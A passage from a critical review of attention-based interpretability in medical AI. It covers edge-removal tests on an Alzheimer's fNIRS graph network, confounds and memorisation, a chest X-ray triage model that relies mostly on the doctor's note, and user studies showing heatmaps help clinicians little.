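*Interpretable Network-Level Biomarker Discovery for Alzheimer's Stage Assessment* includes the removal test that SHIELD lacks. The study used near-infrared light to measure blood oxygen in the front of the brain in 83 people at rest, of whom 19 had Alzheimer's disease, 37 had mild cognitive impairment, and 27 were healthy. In each person's graph, the nodes are the 48 measurement channels, and edges join channels whose signals rise and fall in complexity together. A four-layer GAT sorted the graphs into the three groups with a macro-F1 score of about 0.85.

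The researchers then removed the 10% of edges with the largest attention weights, and macro-F1 fell by 0.231. They also ran 1,000 trials removing the same number of random edges. Macro-F1 fell by only 0.026 on average, and fewer than 1% of the trials lowered it by at least 0.231. This is good evidence that the network relied on the highly weighted edges as a group. It is more convincing than the CVTA test because it uses a random baseline, while the CVTA test used the least attended inputs for comparison. Part of the drop may still come from the graphs being unfamiliar to the network, since removing heavily weighted edges disturbs its averages more than removing random ones.

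The evidence for particular connections is much weaker. The researchers trained the network five times, each time leaving out a different fifth of the participants. Any two training sets shared three quarters of their participants, but the average overlap between two lists of important connections was 0.104, which for lists of ten means about two shared connections. Only four connections appeared on the list in four of the five runs. The researchers shuffled the diagnoses 5,000 times and found that the repeated connections recurred more often than chance would explain, so they reasonably focus on these.

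They also compared the weights between groups. The ten connections that best separated mild impairment from healthy ageing all had lower weights in the impaired group, with p-values from 0.001 to 0.014. Every p-value for Alzheimer's disease against healthy ageing was above 0.11. They interpret the lower weights as reduced coordination between brain regions. But lower weights on some edges into a node mean higher weights on others. Comparing the original correlations between channels would test more directly whether coordination had fallen.

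### From what the model used to what causes the outcome

Even if the network did rely on the connections at the top of the list, those connections could reflect something other than the disease. In the Alzheimer's study, the average age was 66 in the healthy group, 72 in the mild impairment group and 78 in the Alzheimer's group. A network could partly separate the groups by detecting age, and a removal test would correctly identify the connections it used to do so. The researchers found no significant correlation between age and the complexity of the signals, but this does not rule out an effect of age on the connections between channels.

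Ubaida and colleagues give a clearer example of accurate prediction without insight. The system they audited included two autism questionnaires whose labels depended only on whether the answers added up to at least a certain number. For 1,054 toddlers, checking whether the total was at least four reproduced every label. A faithful explanation of a model trained on those answers would highlight them but reveal only how to score the questionnaire.

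A network can also memorise its training data. Someone who saw the outputs of one of Ubaida and colleagues' brain-scan networks could tell who had been in its training data with an area under the curve of 0.710, where 0.5 is chance. The network recognised autism less well, at 0.610. An explanation of its prediction for a training participant might therefore describe peculiarities of that person's scan. Testing on patients from other hospitals can expose such problems. When Ubaida and colleagues did this, a GAT scored 0.648 and a support vector machine, a simpler classifier, scored 0.679.

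Even a pattern that holds in new patients may not be a cause of the disease. Altered brain connections might result from Alzheimer's disease, or from some other condition that accompanies it. Such a pattern could still be a useful biomarker, since a biomarker only has to indicate the disease. A causal claim needs a physical intervention, such as blocking a cell type in mice, because removing an edge from a graph changes only the neural network's input.

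### Doctors' opinions of heatmaps

Researchers sometimes ask doctors to judge attention maps. Ghulam, Mittal and Ukwatta (2026), in *Cross-modal triage network*, built a system that rates the urgency of a chest X-ray from the image and the doctor's note requesting it. The note supplies the query for attention over 64 patches of the image. One of the authors, a radiologist, graded 116 of the resulting heatmaps and found 54.3% acceptable. Another 26.7% missed the disease entirely, mostly because the attention fell on hardware such as pacemaker leads.

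The next table shows how well different versions of the system agreed with the urgency labels, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

| Input to the model | Agreement with the labels |
|---|---|
| X-ray only | 0.449 |
| Note only | 0.940 |
| Both, joined without attention | 0.942 |
| Both, with attention | 0.934 |

Adding the X-ray did not improve the score, so the full system may barely have used it. The attention layer produces a heatmap even if the prediction comes almost entirely from the note. Ghulam and colleagues hid the note in a tenth of the training batches to make the network use the image, but they did not measure how much the network used it. A simple test would be to give the trained system the same note with another patient's X-ray.

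Some argue that a heatmap centred on a pacemaker alerts the doctor that the model is relying on the device rather than the disease. This is true only if the prediction depended on the highlighted area. If the prediction came from the note instead, that heatmap would mislead the doctor, and so would a reassuring one centred on the disease.

The labels, which a program had derived from written reports, were also a problem. On 100 cases, their agreement with the radiologist's own ratings was only 0.10. The system's agreement with the radiologist was 0.14, and neither figure was distinguishable from chance. Even a faithful heatmap would therefore show only how the system reproduces the labels, which may have little to do with how urgent a case is.

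In other studies, clinicians gave their opinions more directly. In *How Do Medical MLLMs Fail?* (2026), five clinicians compared pairs of attention maps for 20 cases and chose the one that looked more "clinically reasonable and trustworthy". This tests plausibility. In *Multimodal Attention-Aware Fusion for Diagnosing Distal Myopathy* (2025), seven clinicians assessed heatmaps from a model for diagnosing a muscle disease. Five fully distrusted the model and the other two tended to distrust it. Radiologists complained that the highlights were too broad or in the wrong place.

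### Do explanations help people predict a model?

Akula and Zhu (2022), in *Attention cannot be an Explanation*, tested whether explanations help people predict when a network will be right. They randomly assigned 180 people from a university psychology pool, none with a background in computer vision, to nine groups. Everyone saw bird photographs and a network's guesses at the species. Eight groups also saw explanations, with a different method for each group, and the ninth saw none.

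The participants then had to judge which images the network would classify correctly. Akula and Zhu computed two percentages:

- Justified positive trust is the share of the network's correct answers that the participant expected to be correct.
- Justified negative trust is the share of its mistakes that the participant expected to be mistakes.

The measure of reliance is proportional to the sum of positive trust and negative trust. Someone who always expects the network to be right scores 100% for positive trust and 0% for negative trust, so a high total requires telling the network's correct predictions from its incorrect ones.

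None of the five methods that produced heatmaps improved trust or reliance significantly over no explanation. Two other methods did significantly better than the heatmaps. One named the concepts that influenced the network, such as stripes, and the other showed what change to the image would have led to a different answer. On a scale from 0 to 9, usefulness ratings averaged 1.5 to 2.1 for the heatmaps and 6.1 to 7.4 for the three methods without heatmaps. Ratings for understandability and confidence did not differ significantly.

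Akula and Zhu also showed people explanations from three networks of different quality and asked them to rate how reliable each network was. Heatmaps helped no more than the predictions alone. In a smaller study with eight people over several sessions, reliance grew less with heatmaps than without any explanation.

The experiment tested saliency methods, including LIME and layer-wise relevance propagation, which Akula and Zhu call attention. It did not test attention weights, because the network, VGG-16, has no attention layer. Akula and Zhu chose images because earlier work had suggested that heatmaps were faithful for images, but they did not check this for their network. The results suggest that highlighting the important parts of an image may not help people predict a network's mistakes. This would be a problem for attention heatmaps too, even if they were faithful. However, with about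 20 people per group, the study could have missed a modest benefit.

In *User Perception of Attention Visualizations*, Carvallo, Parra and colleagues (2025) tested attention weights with five medical experts, who each sorted 200 research abstracts by type of study, such as systematic review or randomised trial. A transformer suggested a label with its probability, and the interface highlighted words according to the attention weights in the transformer's last layer, averaged over heads. The model was very accurate, with an average F1 score of 0.97.

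The experts did not find the highlighted words very helpful. On a scale from 1 to 5, their average ratings of the highlights peaked at around 3, whereas their ratings of the predicted probability averaged more than 4 for every type of article. The display also affected the ratings. For systematic reviews, the highlights scored 2.58 when important words had a darker background and 1.75 when they had bars under them. Both displays used weights from the same model, so the difference in ratings cannot reflect how faithful the weights were.

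In a workload questionnaire scored out of 100, the experts reported less mental demand with coloured backgrounds (37.2) than with plain text (46.1), but they rated their performance higher with plain text (61.6) than with coloured backgrounds (55.3). These differences are small compared with the variation in the answers, and only five people took part.

The choice of layer may partly explain the low ratings, since Abnar and Zuidema found that the last layer's raw weights were a poor guide to importance in their models. Carvallo and colleagues did not test whether their own weights were faithful. The ratings measure how helpful the experts found the highlights, not whether the highlights made them faster or more accurate.
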